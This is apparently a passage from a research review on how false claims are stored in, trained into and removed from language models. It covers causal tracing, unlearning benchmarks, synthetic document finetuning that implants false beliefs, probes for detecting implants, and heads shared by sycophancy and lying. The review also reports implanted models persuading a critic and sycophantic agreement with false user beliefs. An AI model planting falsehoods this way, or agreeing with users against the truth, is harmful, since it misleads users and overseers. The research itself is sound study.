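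Tracing can still correctly identify where a fact passes through the model, even if an edit elsewhere can change the answer. Suppose a model chooses between "Seattle" and "Portland" by adding up the support from each layer, and only layers 16 to 20 contribute, adding 4 points for "Seattle" in total. Restoring those layers brings the 4 points back, so tracing correctly identifies them. Editing layer 6 to add 6 points for "Portland" would change the answer because "Portland" would then have more points than "Seattle".

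Layers in a real model do more than add, because each one depends on the output of earlier layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can override information in this way, but they find it surprising that editing works at so many layers. If they are right, a successful edit can leave the original fact in place, and weakening the edit later might bring the fact back.

Their result did not end the practice. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a recent unlearning method, still selects its layers by causal tracing, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

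### Targeting the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide but argue that a better kind of localisation helps. To recall an athlete's sport, a model first adds the sport to the activation at the athlete's name, a step they call fact lookup. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick the extraction components. Editing those components leaves the sport in the activations, where other components can still use it.

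To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. The answers in CounterFact don't fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they used path patching, which changes only the signal that one component sends to another. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components.

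They then fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to replace the correct answers to 16 or 64 facts with false ones. Edits to the lookup components carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than the other edits did. In the task with individual athletes, they beat the other edits by more than 40 per cent on how often the model chose the new answer.

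They also retrained the edited models on half of the old facts to see whether the other half came back. Models edited at components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the other half, compared with about 20 per cent for lookup edits. Consistent with this, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after edits based on tracing, even though the model answered with the new one.

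The gain in precision was smaller. On CounterFact, lookup edits changed similar facts slightly less often than the other edits. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, most selections of components performed about equally. The relearning result comes only from the task with individual athletes, because no model relearned the CounterFact answers, whichever components had been edited.

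### Models with a known storage place

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which parameters store a fact, so a localisation method can fail either because it picked the wrong place or because the place doesn't matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these explanations by choosing the place themselves. They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and worked in three steps:

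1. Train the whole model on 90 per cent of the questions, the retain set.
2. Train only a random 10 per cent of the stored vectors in the MLPs on the remaining questions, the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating either the same vectors or an equally large random group from elsewhere.

The table shows how well each choice combined forgetting with retention over the course of unlearning, and higher scores are better. WGA, NPO and DPO train the model away from the answers in different ways, while RMU disrupts the model's activations.

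| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, true region | Llama 3.1 8B, other region | OLMo 2 7B, true region | OLMo 2 7B, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the forget set, and again the other region did about as well. This suggests that many different sets of parameters can produce the same forgetting. When they tested three published localisation methods on ordinary fine-tuned models, all three did worse than choosing vectors at random.

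Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *LACUNA*, a testbed of two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They divided the profiles of 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on a group's profiles changed only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text changed all the weights. The profiles to forget and the profiles to keep came from different groups.

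Boglioni and colleagues could then use AUROC to measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above chance, although it suppressed the addresses well. When they gave a simple method the correct weights, it scored 0.915. It suppressed the addresses about as well as SimNPO, kept more of the other addresses and did less harm to general ability.

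Boglioni and colleagues also tested how easily the unlearning could be undone. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times. The method with the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licences.

### Why the results conflict

Lee and colleagues probably disagree with Boglioni and colleagues largely because the two groups' models stored retained knowledge in different places. Lee and colleagues trained every parameter on the facts to keep, so the true region contained some of that knowledge too. In LACUNA, the profiles to forget and the profiles to keep were in separate weights, so editing the correct weights could hardly damage the profiles to keep. The vaccine claim in an ordinary model is closer to Lee and colleagues' case, because training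 normally updates all the parameters on every text.

The studies also tested forgetting differently. Lee and colleagues judged it by the models' outputs, while Guo and colleagues and LACUNA reported the clearest benefits of targeting the right location when researchers tried to restore the knowledge. Location may therefore matter more for durable removal than for suppressing an answer. LACUNA's evidence for this is incomplete because the method that targeted the correct weights also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. A cleaner comparison would apply the same objective to a random set of weights of equal size.

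Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, report results closer to those of Hase and colleagues. They injected synthetic facts into Qwen2.5 7B through known parameters and located them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts, either by changing the model's own weights or by training LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights. Adapters worked better for 35 facts, but the better method matched where the fact was stored for only 17. This is roughly the number of matches to expect if half the facts had been injected through the weights and half through adapters, since adapters were almost always better for unlearning regardless of storage.

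They also compared ways of selecting weights on a version of TOFU. By the reported margins, random selection beat selection by storage under both objectives they tried, NPO and SimNPO, which supports Lee and colleagues. Their own method instead predicts what an update to each group of weights would do:

score = (forgetting − damage) / (unspecific change + ε)

The terms come from products of gradients like the one in the opening section, and ε is again a small constant. On TOFU, the method beat random selection by less than 0.01 on a score of forgetting minus damage. In LACUNA, it beat the selected alternatives under NPO and SimNPO, but several alternatives did better under a third objective, and some rankings changed with the random seed. The best weights to change seem to depend on the objective and the data as well as on where the fact is stored.

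None of these experiments required separating a false claim from its denial. In LACUNA, the details to forget and the details to keep were of different types, such as email addresses and birth cities, because some methods struggled when the types were the same. One such method, AlphaEdit, could not selectively forget similar data, and stronger settings lowered recall of both sets almost equally. Where a claim is stored is also a different question from whether it is entangled with other content. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) examines entanglement by changing how models are trained.

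### Components shared by sycophancy and lying

A component that affects false answers may also have other functions. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. The study covered twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between users who were right and users who were wrong, and again by how much it differed between true and false statements on other subjects. The top heads in the two rankings overlapped by 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67 per cent.

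In Gemma 2 2B, the two lists shared 13 of their top 15 heads. The overlap fell to 5 when the comparison task no longer involved judging correctness. Setting the shared heads to zero raised the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging statements hardly changed (69 to 70 per cent). A similar test on Qwen3 8B is less informative because the model's accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

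These results seem to conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lying. Pandey's probes for sycophancy transferred to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. But Ying and colleagues defined sycophancy by whether the model gave up its own answer, while Pandey defined it by whether the user was right. Pandey's sycophancy direction may therefore partly represent whether the user's statement is false, which would make its overlap with a truth direction less surprising.

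The same heads can write different directions for different behaviors. When models agreed or disagreed with contested opinions, they used many of the same heads as for factual correctness, but the heads wrote a nearly perpendicular direction, with a cosine below 0.14. Ablating a head removes everything it writes, while erasing a single direction, as in the probing studies, could in principle leave the head's other outputs intact.

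The heads appear to carry a signal about correctness that isn't specific to any subject, so they are a poor target for removing the claim about vaccines. Ablating them might make the model more likely to agree with users who already believe the claim. Nor is removing the heads necessary to make a model agree with false beliefs less often. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with false beliefs 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, yet 51 of its top 72 heads were still shared, compared with 57 in Llama 3.1 70B.

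### Two ways to be misled

Ablation can miss an important component because others compensate for it. In Pandey's experiments, ablating the shared heads no longer had the expected effect in models with 70 billion parameters, although patching the same heads still did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy and cites work by McGrath and colleagues, who call such compensation the "hydra effect".

For example, suppose component A contributes 5 points to a false answer. Component B normally contributes nothing, but it contributes 4 points when A's signal is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the total by only 1 point, and ablating B alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Ablating them together removes all 5 points. A developer who tested components one at a time would wrongly conclude that the claim is stored elsewhere.

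Patching can produce the opposite error when researchers copy only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose that a differs between two prompts but no later layer uses it, while b is always zero in normal use but would strongly affect the answer if it were active. The first prompt has the activation a, the second has −a, and the researcher tests the direction

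v = (a + b)/√2

To patch along v, the researcher adds the difference between the two activations along v to the second activation:

−a + (2a·v)v = −a + (a + b) = b

The patched activation contains b, which neither prompt produced. The answer changes only because b activates a pathway that is normally dormant, but the change makes it look as if v carries the information that separates the two prompts. Patching a alone has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching b alone has no effect because it is zero in both runs.

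Copying the whole activation also has no effect, since it turns −a into a. A direction that changes the answer more than the whole activation does is therefore suspicious. This check is particularly important for searches that select directions by their effect on the output, such as Steele and colleagues' search on the colours of cups.

### A test for one false claim

Testing the location of the claim that vaccines cause autism requires a model that asserts it. Many current assistants would reject it, so researchers may need a base model or one trained to assert the claim. They could measure the claim's strength as

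m = log P("yes") − log P("no")

after the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" A similar question to which the model answers "no", such as "Do vitamins cause autism?", provides a baseline. After selecting candidate components on some wordings of the question, researchers could run five tests on the others:

1. **Necessity.** Replace the candidates' outputs with their averages. If the model needs them, m should fall towards the baseline.
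2. **Sufficiency.** Copy the candidates' activations from the vaccine question into the vitamin question, and check whether the answer changes to "yes". Compare this with copying whole activations.
3. **Specificity.** Repeat the ablation on true claims about vaccines, about autism and about other causes, and on sentences that deny or report the false claim. Compare the damage with that from ablating random components of the same number and size.
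4. **Redundancy.** Search the ablated model for new candidates and ablate both sets together. Then fine-tune the model briefly on related material that doesn't state the claim, and check whether the claim returns.
5. **Paraphrase.** Repeat the tests with new wordings, multiple-choice questions and requests for advice, such as whether to delay a child's vaccination.

The specificity test needs to check true statements about the same subject as well as the usual neighbouring facts. In CounterFact, neighbouring facts share a relation but have different subjects, as with "Paris is in France" and "Marseille is in France". For the vaccine claim, the knowledge most at risk includes true statements about vaccines, such as "Vaccines prevent measles".

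| Test | Localised claim | Distributed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablating a few components removes most of the effect | Small sets of components have little effect |
| Sufficiency | Copying the same few components restores the claim | Many components are needed, or several different sets each work |
| Redundancy | A second search finds little, and the claim does not return | A second search finds substitutes, or the claim returns easily |
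| Paraphrase | The same components matter for every wording | Different wordings depend on different components |

Researchers have not agreed on thresholds for "most" or "little", so they should set them before running the tests. A set that is sufficient but not necessary, like Pandey's heads in the largest models, suggests redundancy and counts as distributed here.

Specificity is not in the table because it measures whether true claims share the components, not how many components there are. A localised claim can still share its components with true claims.

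Even when a claim passes every test, the place where it is stored may not be the best place to remove it. Given the results of Hase and colleagues and Qian and colleagues, a developer should try the same edit in several places, including randomly chosen ones, and compare how much each edit damages neighbouring claims and how easily the false claim returns.

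## Experiments that train falsehoods into a model

Researchers can also train a false claim into a model and study the result. When a model learns a claim in pretraining, nobody knows which documents it came from or what the model would be like without it. Researchers who add the claim by fine-tuning know what they added and can compare the model before and after. They can also train another copy on matching true statements to separate the effects of the falsehood from those of the extra training.

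Comparing the model with a copy trained on true versions of the same texts can change the conclusion. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false capital cities, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points. A copy trained on the true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that could easily be chance, so nearly all the damage came from the training itself and not from the falsehoods.

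Most of the claims in these experiments are made up, such as a wrong temperature for baking cakes. The main exception is a set of real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. For the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the procedure is as follows:

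1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which bakers use 450°F, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model generate 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. The model plans the types of document first, then writes the documents and revises them.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
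4. Fine-tune the model to predict the next token, using LoRA adapters. The loss doesn't count the marker.

The marker and the web texts make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. The model learns to write such documents when it sees the marker, but still learns the claim.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit, like ROME, changes a weight matrix directly. The change Δ should produce the new answer for the edited subject's key, but AlphaEdit also requires Δk to stay close to zero for the keys k of knowledge to be preserved. AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another in a single sentence, so they had to break each claim's background story into many one-sentence edits.

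They sorted the claims into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
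| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The claim that vaccines cause autism doesn't fit neatly into any of these classes. It contradicts medical knowledge, but a model's training data probably also includes many texts that assert it. This matters because SDF worked better when the original model assigned a higher probability to the false answer (r² was near 0.6 on most measures).

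### Whether models act on an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the claims in tasks that didn't mention them. For the cake claim, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models changed by SDF or prompting mostly acted on the claims, except for the egregious ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly on these tasks, and the method often implanted only one aspect of a claim.

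SDF and prompting produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in texts that agreed with the false claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models usually kept it and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning also made little difference. In tests, Qwen3 32B rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

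Training on egregiously false claims had less robust effects. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had therefore retained the correct law, and which law it used depended on the task.

Models applied a claim more widely when they were trained on varied documents. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the background story answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on indirect tasks. If this also holds for pretraining, misinformation that circulates in many forms may have more connections to the rest of a model's knowledge than a slogan that people repeat word for word.

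Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the source by attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the results were about the same. This doesn't fit well with the theory of Joshi and colleagues that models group text by whether its source is reliable. However, replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, so the style of a document may matter more than who it is attributed to.

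### What probes find in the activations

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge questions to find out how the models represented the claims. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the original. For most claims, except the egregious ones, the probe usually classified the implanted answer as true and the original as false. SDF thus changed how the models represented the claims as well as what they asserted. The role-play training of Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, barely moved false statements along the truth direction.

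The probe gave similar results for prompted models, even though those models often abandoned the claims when challenged. Perhaps a prompt changes what the model treats as true, but only until something in the conversation contradicts it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that prompts sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so that a false answer might be better described as honest than as a lie. It argues that establishing what a fine-tuned model believes raises similar problems. In either case, a standard probe cannot distinguish a deep implant from a shallow one.

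Slocum and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. These adversarial probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

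The researchers go too far in calling the missed claims linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, because each probe had to detect a claim using a direction learned from other subjects. A probe's failure on new material doesn't prove that no direction would work, as Ying and colleagues found with their types of truth. A safer reading is that the missed claims lacked whatever marked the other implanted falsehoods.

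To find out what the mark was, Slocum and colleagues examined one of the adversarial probes with a sparse autoencoder. If an SAE rewrites an activation x as a sum of features zᵢdᵢ, plus a constant, then the score of a probe with weights w is roughly

w·x = sum of zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

A feature raises the truth score if w·dᵢ is positive and lowers it if w·dᵢ is negative. Besides the expected features for true and false statements, the notable ones were features for hypothetical scenarios, which lowered the score, and features for "normalness", such as ordinary or culturally conservative text, which raised it.

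The hypothetical features could mean that the model treats implanted claims somewhat like suppositions. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, so the normalness features may only show that the probe learned to detect how the documents presented the claims.

A probe can separate an implanted claim from ordinary knowledge even if the model doesn't disbelieve the claim, because the probe can use any consistent difference between them, including the wording of the training texts or how recently the model learned the fact. The 20 true implants partly control for this, because a probe that only detected implants would wrongly label them false. When the researchers left them out, the probes detected the false claims about events before the cutoff more easily. At least some of the difference therefore seems to reflect how the model learned a claim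 rather than whether the claim is false.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen.

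The measure was how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. On some indirect questions, the trained model nearly matched models trained on each fact separately. But it abandoned the facts more easily when users pushed back, and it did worse on claims dated after the knowledge cutoff.

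Since a model can learn to act as if it believes something, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief in its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts activations from the middle of the model into scores for words. At each layer, it multiplies the activation h by a matrix J, which approximates how changes at that layer affect the final layer, and then applies the model's output step. They measured the scores for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" at each token of an answer.

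The original model had a much higher falsity score when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. An ordinary SDF model did too, except when its own training had implanted that fact. In the new model, false facts in the tag scored about as low as true ones.

Because the tests used new facts, the model can't have learned in training that each one was true. It seems to have learned a general rule to stop flagging whatever the tag contains. This fits the work of Steele and colleagues, who found that a model stored a claim's content separately from whether it should report a belief or a fact. A developer might then be able to change how a model treats a false claim without removing what it knows about the claim.

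A low falsity score is still weaker evidence than a high one. The model might represent disbelief in a form that the chosen words don't capture. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted the lens to the original model, so it may work less well on a changed model. In the main comparison, the original model processed answers written by the new model, which could have raised the original model's score. They found similar results when they read the activations at the prompt, before any answer, which makes that explanation less likely.

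They also found that ordinary SDF had a side effect of making models worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. They asked models whether entities were real or fictional and compared the probability of "real" for 24 real entities with that for 24 fictional ones, including invented names the models had never seen. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two groups apart, while the model trained with tags kept most of it. Scores on three general benchmarks barely changed in either case, so implanting one falsehood can apparently damage a broad distinction that ordinary capability tests don't measure.

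### Direct answers and decisions

The models that Tian and Rizoiu trained on false capitals almost always gave the false answer to direct questions, but the training had only a limited effect on a game that depended on the same facts. In the game, called Guess the Capital, a program with fixed rules chooses a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ in the answers to four of the questions, so one mistake can't change the choice. For the program to pick the false capital over the true one, the model's answers usually have to favor the false one on three of the four questions that separate them.

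The direct test is much easier to fail because it only compares the probabilities of two answers, such as "Paris" and "Berlin". A model can give "Berlin" the higher probability without applying that answer consistently. But the game's tolerance for error doesn't explain the whole gap. On single questions whose answers differ between the two capitals, the smallest model's answer matched the false capital in only 42.4 per cent of games, compared with 27 to 29 per cent after truthful training.

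Models also made errors that had no obvious connection to the false fact. Gemma 2 9B chose the false capital in 13.4 per cent of games, up from 3.1 per cent after truthful training, but its overall accuracy fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, so most of the extra errors were other cities. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, together they can point to a third city.

A model can pass the direct test and still have changed. After a smaller amount of false training, one small model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but in those cases its preference had shrunk from 18.4 units of log probability per token to 0.15. The same cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice became the false capital. A test that records only which answer the model prefers could similarly mislead someone checking whether unlearning had worked.

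These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models applied false claims widely. The training material probably explains the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used simple repeated statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a lack of variety mostly hurts performance on indirect tasks. A false capital for a well-known country is also close to the egregious class, where SDF worked least well.

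Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on the true capitals. In the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. But they won only 10.8 per cent of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same correction but had never been trained on the falsehoods won 88.4 per cent.

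The models chose the old false answer in few of these games, so it was not the main cause. They also did badly on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, where either capital leads to the same answer. They got 39.1 per cent of these right, compared with 86.1 per cent for the other corrected models. Adding a falsehood and then correcting it had damaged the model's ability to use the true fact. The effect may be specific to this setup, which used one model and three runs. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still won 82.7 per cent of games.

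### The Australian bushfire posts

The same researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on real misinformation, Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the training text. The researchers trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. All the copies then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

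Across three training runs, the models trained on the posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, with individual runs ranging from 2 to 8 of 12 answers. The claim appeared in 3 answers after corrected training and 1 after neutral training. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the inflated count of 183. The others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

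Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording independently. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led models to claim arson arrests in 8 of 12 answers when the count was 183, and in 7 of 12 when it was the correct 24. Passages that described charges over deliberately lit fires never led models to claim arson arrests, although the models repeated the count of 183 in 5 of 12 answers when the passages gave it.

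With the count at 24, the arrest wording is only mildly misleading, since people charged with lighting fires may well have been arrested too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models learn the number and the wording separately than that they absorb serious falsehoods. It still illustrates a problem for removal. A model that writes "24 people were arrested for arson" has the number, place and event right but connects them wrongly, so deleting any of the three would delete something true.

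The models also kept overestimating a number after they had mostly stopped repeating the exact false figure. Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, where the true count was 24, and checked whether the answers exceeded 50 and 100. As training continued, replies giving the figure 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts explain only some of the errors, because models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96 cases, often giving the number 133. Corrected training reduced the wrong results to 48, though none of the final models gave the true count.

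### Training on claims labelled false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labelling misinformation in the training data would stop models from believing it. They started every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. The labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily identify a labelled document as untrustworthy, but they didn't apply the label to what they learned from the document.

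Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same in Qwen3 8B, with labels at both the start and end of each document. One set of documents contained the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows how often the trained models identified the planted content as fictional.

| Planted content | Unlabelled documents | Documents labelled false | Unlabelled documents, with Goggles |
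|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic gold | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| "Dentist" scenario | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| "Novelists" set | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| "Mixed" set | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The labels didn't help overall. Penman suggests that one reason may be that a label has few tokens compared with the document. Training rewards the model for predicting every sentence, and nearly all of them assume that the claim is true. Base models can also fail to use negation in much shorter texts. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports two base models whose truth direction did not reflect the word "not", although probes could read the truth of every negated statement.

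The last column shows the results for Penman's proposed solution, Goggles, which are small networks that edit the gradients during fine-tuning. Penman first gave the original model a prompt identifying which content was fictional and recorded its answers to questions about that content. Penman then trained the Goggles to change the gradients so that a model fine-tuned on the documents without the prompt would give similar answers. The trained Goggles also worked on new documents, without the prompt or any labels, and the models' scores on two capability tests did not fall.

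This suggests that an ordinary model can learn a claim in detail and still treat it as fiction, which is close to what a developer would want for misinformation. The usual training objective doesn't produce this result. But the evidence comes from one small model and mostly invented claims, and treating a claim as fiction is not quite the same as learning that people believe it and why it is wrong.

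The form of the label may also matter. In an informal experiment, gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false had little effect on whether models believed it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, significantly reduced belief. Raza and colleagues trained models that did learn to reject false claims. They paired each claim with a correction instead of labeling a long document that asserted it.

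Slocum and colleagues completely prevented false facts from being implanted in models by training on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the facts were true. After they removed the instruction, the models no longer held the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play without changing its usual beliefs. But the instruction contained the false facts in full, so the model could also have copied them from the prompt without storing them.

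Other evidence also suggests that personas matter when models train on false material. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models trained on wrong advice. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they showed that persona features can control emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that such training can produce. If so, suppressing a persona feature might restore good behaviour while leaving the false advice in the model.

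### Why a fresh implant may be easier to find

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals, including 20 trained by SDF. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning and computed, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

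They then translated δ into words and also added it to the activations while the model wrote. For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding δ turned a request for a joke into text about cakes. A GPT-5 agent that could see such results was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only question the model.

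The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning set concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by favouring that subject in all contexts. Removing δ made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts and better at predicting unrelated ones. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the traces but sometimes also weakened the implant.

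A claim learned in pretraining wouldn't leave this kind of trace, because it makes up a tiny part of varied training data and no earlier version of the model lacks only that claim. Real misinformation also appears alongside texts that contradict it, while SDF documents all agree. Krestnikov's small models learned a false rule about as well as the true one under similar conditions.

LoRA adapters make the change even easier to isolate. In the simplest case, where the adapter has rank one, it changes a layer's output for an input x by

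ΔWx = (a·x)b

The adapter therefore changes that output only along the direction b. Slocum and colleagues found that such adapters could implant claims effectively when trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. Pretraining isn't limited to one direction, since it can change all the parameters at once, and the same updates also teach the model true facts.

Even when a falsehood has just been trained into a model, the traces mainly reveal the subject of the training. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. A developer who removes such a trace may only stop the model from bringing up cakes, and the model could still recommend baking them at 450°F.

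## Unlearning trials: what happens to neighbouring true knowledge

Unlearning can fail to remove a false claim, which may survive in another wording or language, and it can damage true knowledge close to the claim. Methods that reduce one of these problems often make the other worse. Only a few trials use false or withdrawn claims, such as climate misinformation, retracted papers and football rumours. The others use capital cities, Wikipedia passages, Harry Potter, invented authors or hazardous biology.

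### The climate trial

*Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Fore, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial on real misinformation, using models that are now old. The researchers took claims about climate change from two public datasets, sorted them into true and false, and had GPT-4 Turbo write a question that each claim could answer. One question asked what the "conspiracy theory" was, so the false claim would have been a correct answer. The researchers replaced such questions by hand.

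They trained Llama 2 7B on the false answers until it told users that global warming was a hoax, then tried to undo the training. Let p(a|q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. Ordinary training raises log p(a|q). Gradient ascent lowers it on the forget set, which is the same as raising the loss. Since log p has no lower limit, gradient ascent never reaches a natural stopping point and can go on to ruin the model. Gradient difference adds a retain term, so that training minimises

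(average of log p(a|q) on the forget set) − λ · (average of log p(a|q) on the retain set)

where λ sets how much the retained answers count. Fore and colleagues compared these methods with fine-tuning on true claims. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer, contradicted it or did neither.

| Llama 2 7B | Agrees with true answers | Contradicts true answers | Agrees with false answers |
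|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| After training on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Then gradient ascent | 24.2% | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| Then gradient difference | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Then fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning false examples reduces harmful output better than training on true ones. Gradient difference produced fewer false answers than fine-tuning, but also far fewer true ones. Nearly half of the answers to the true-claim questions neither agreed with the reference nor contradicted it. In an extreme case, Llama 3 8B mostly stopped giving relevant answers after gradient ascent. It agreed with only 8.8 per cent of the false answers, fewer than before the false training, but also with only 15.6 per cent of the true ones.

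The trial can't show how much true climate knowledge the unlearning destroyed. Training on falsehoods had already halved agreement with the true answers, so the 41.1 per cent agreement after gradient difference could reflect incomplete recovery, new damage or both. The researchers also checked facts unrelated to climate, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, but they report those scores only for the models before unlearning. They did not pair false claims with the true ones closest to them. One model, for instance, generated the claim that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993. To test adjacent knowledge, the researchers could have checked whether the unlearned model still answered correctly when asked if melting ice raises sea levels.

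Some of the labels are doubtful too. One of the two datasets recorded whether a sentence agreed that climate change is a serious concern, and the researchers relabelled agreement as "true" and disagreement as "false". An accurate sentence that sceptics like to quote could therefore end up in the forget set.

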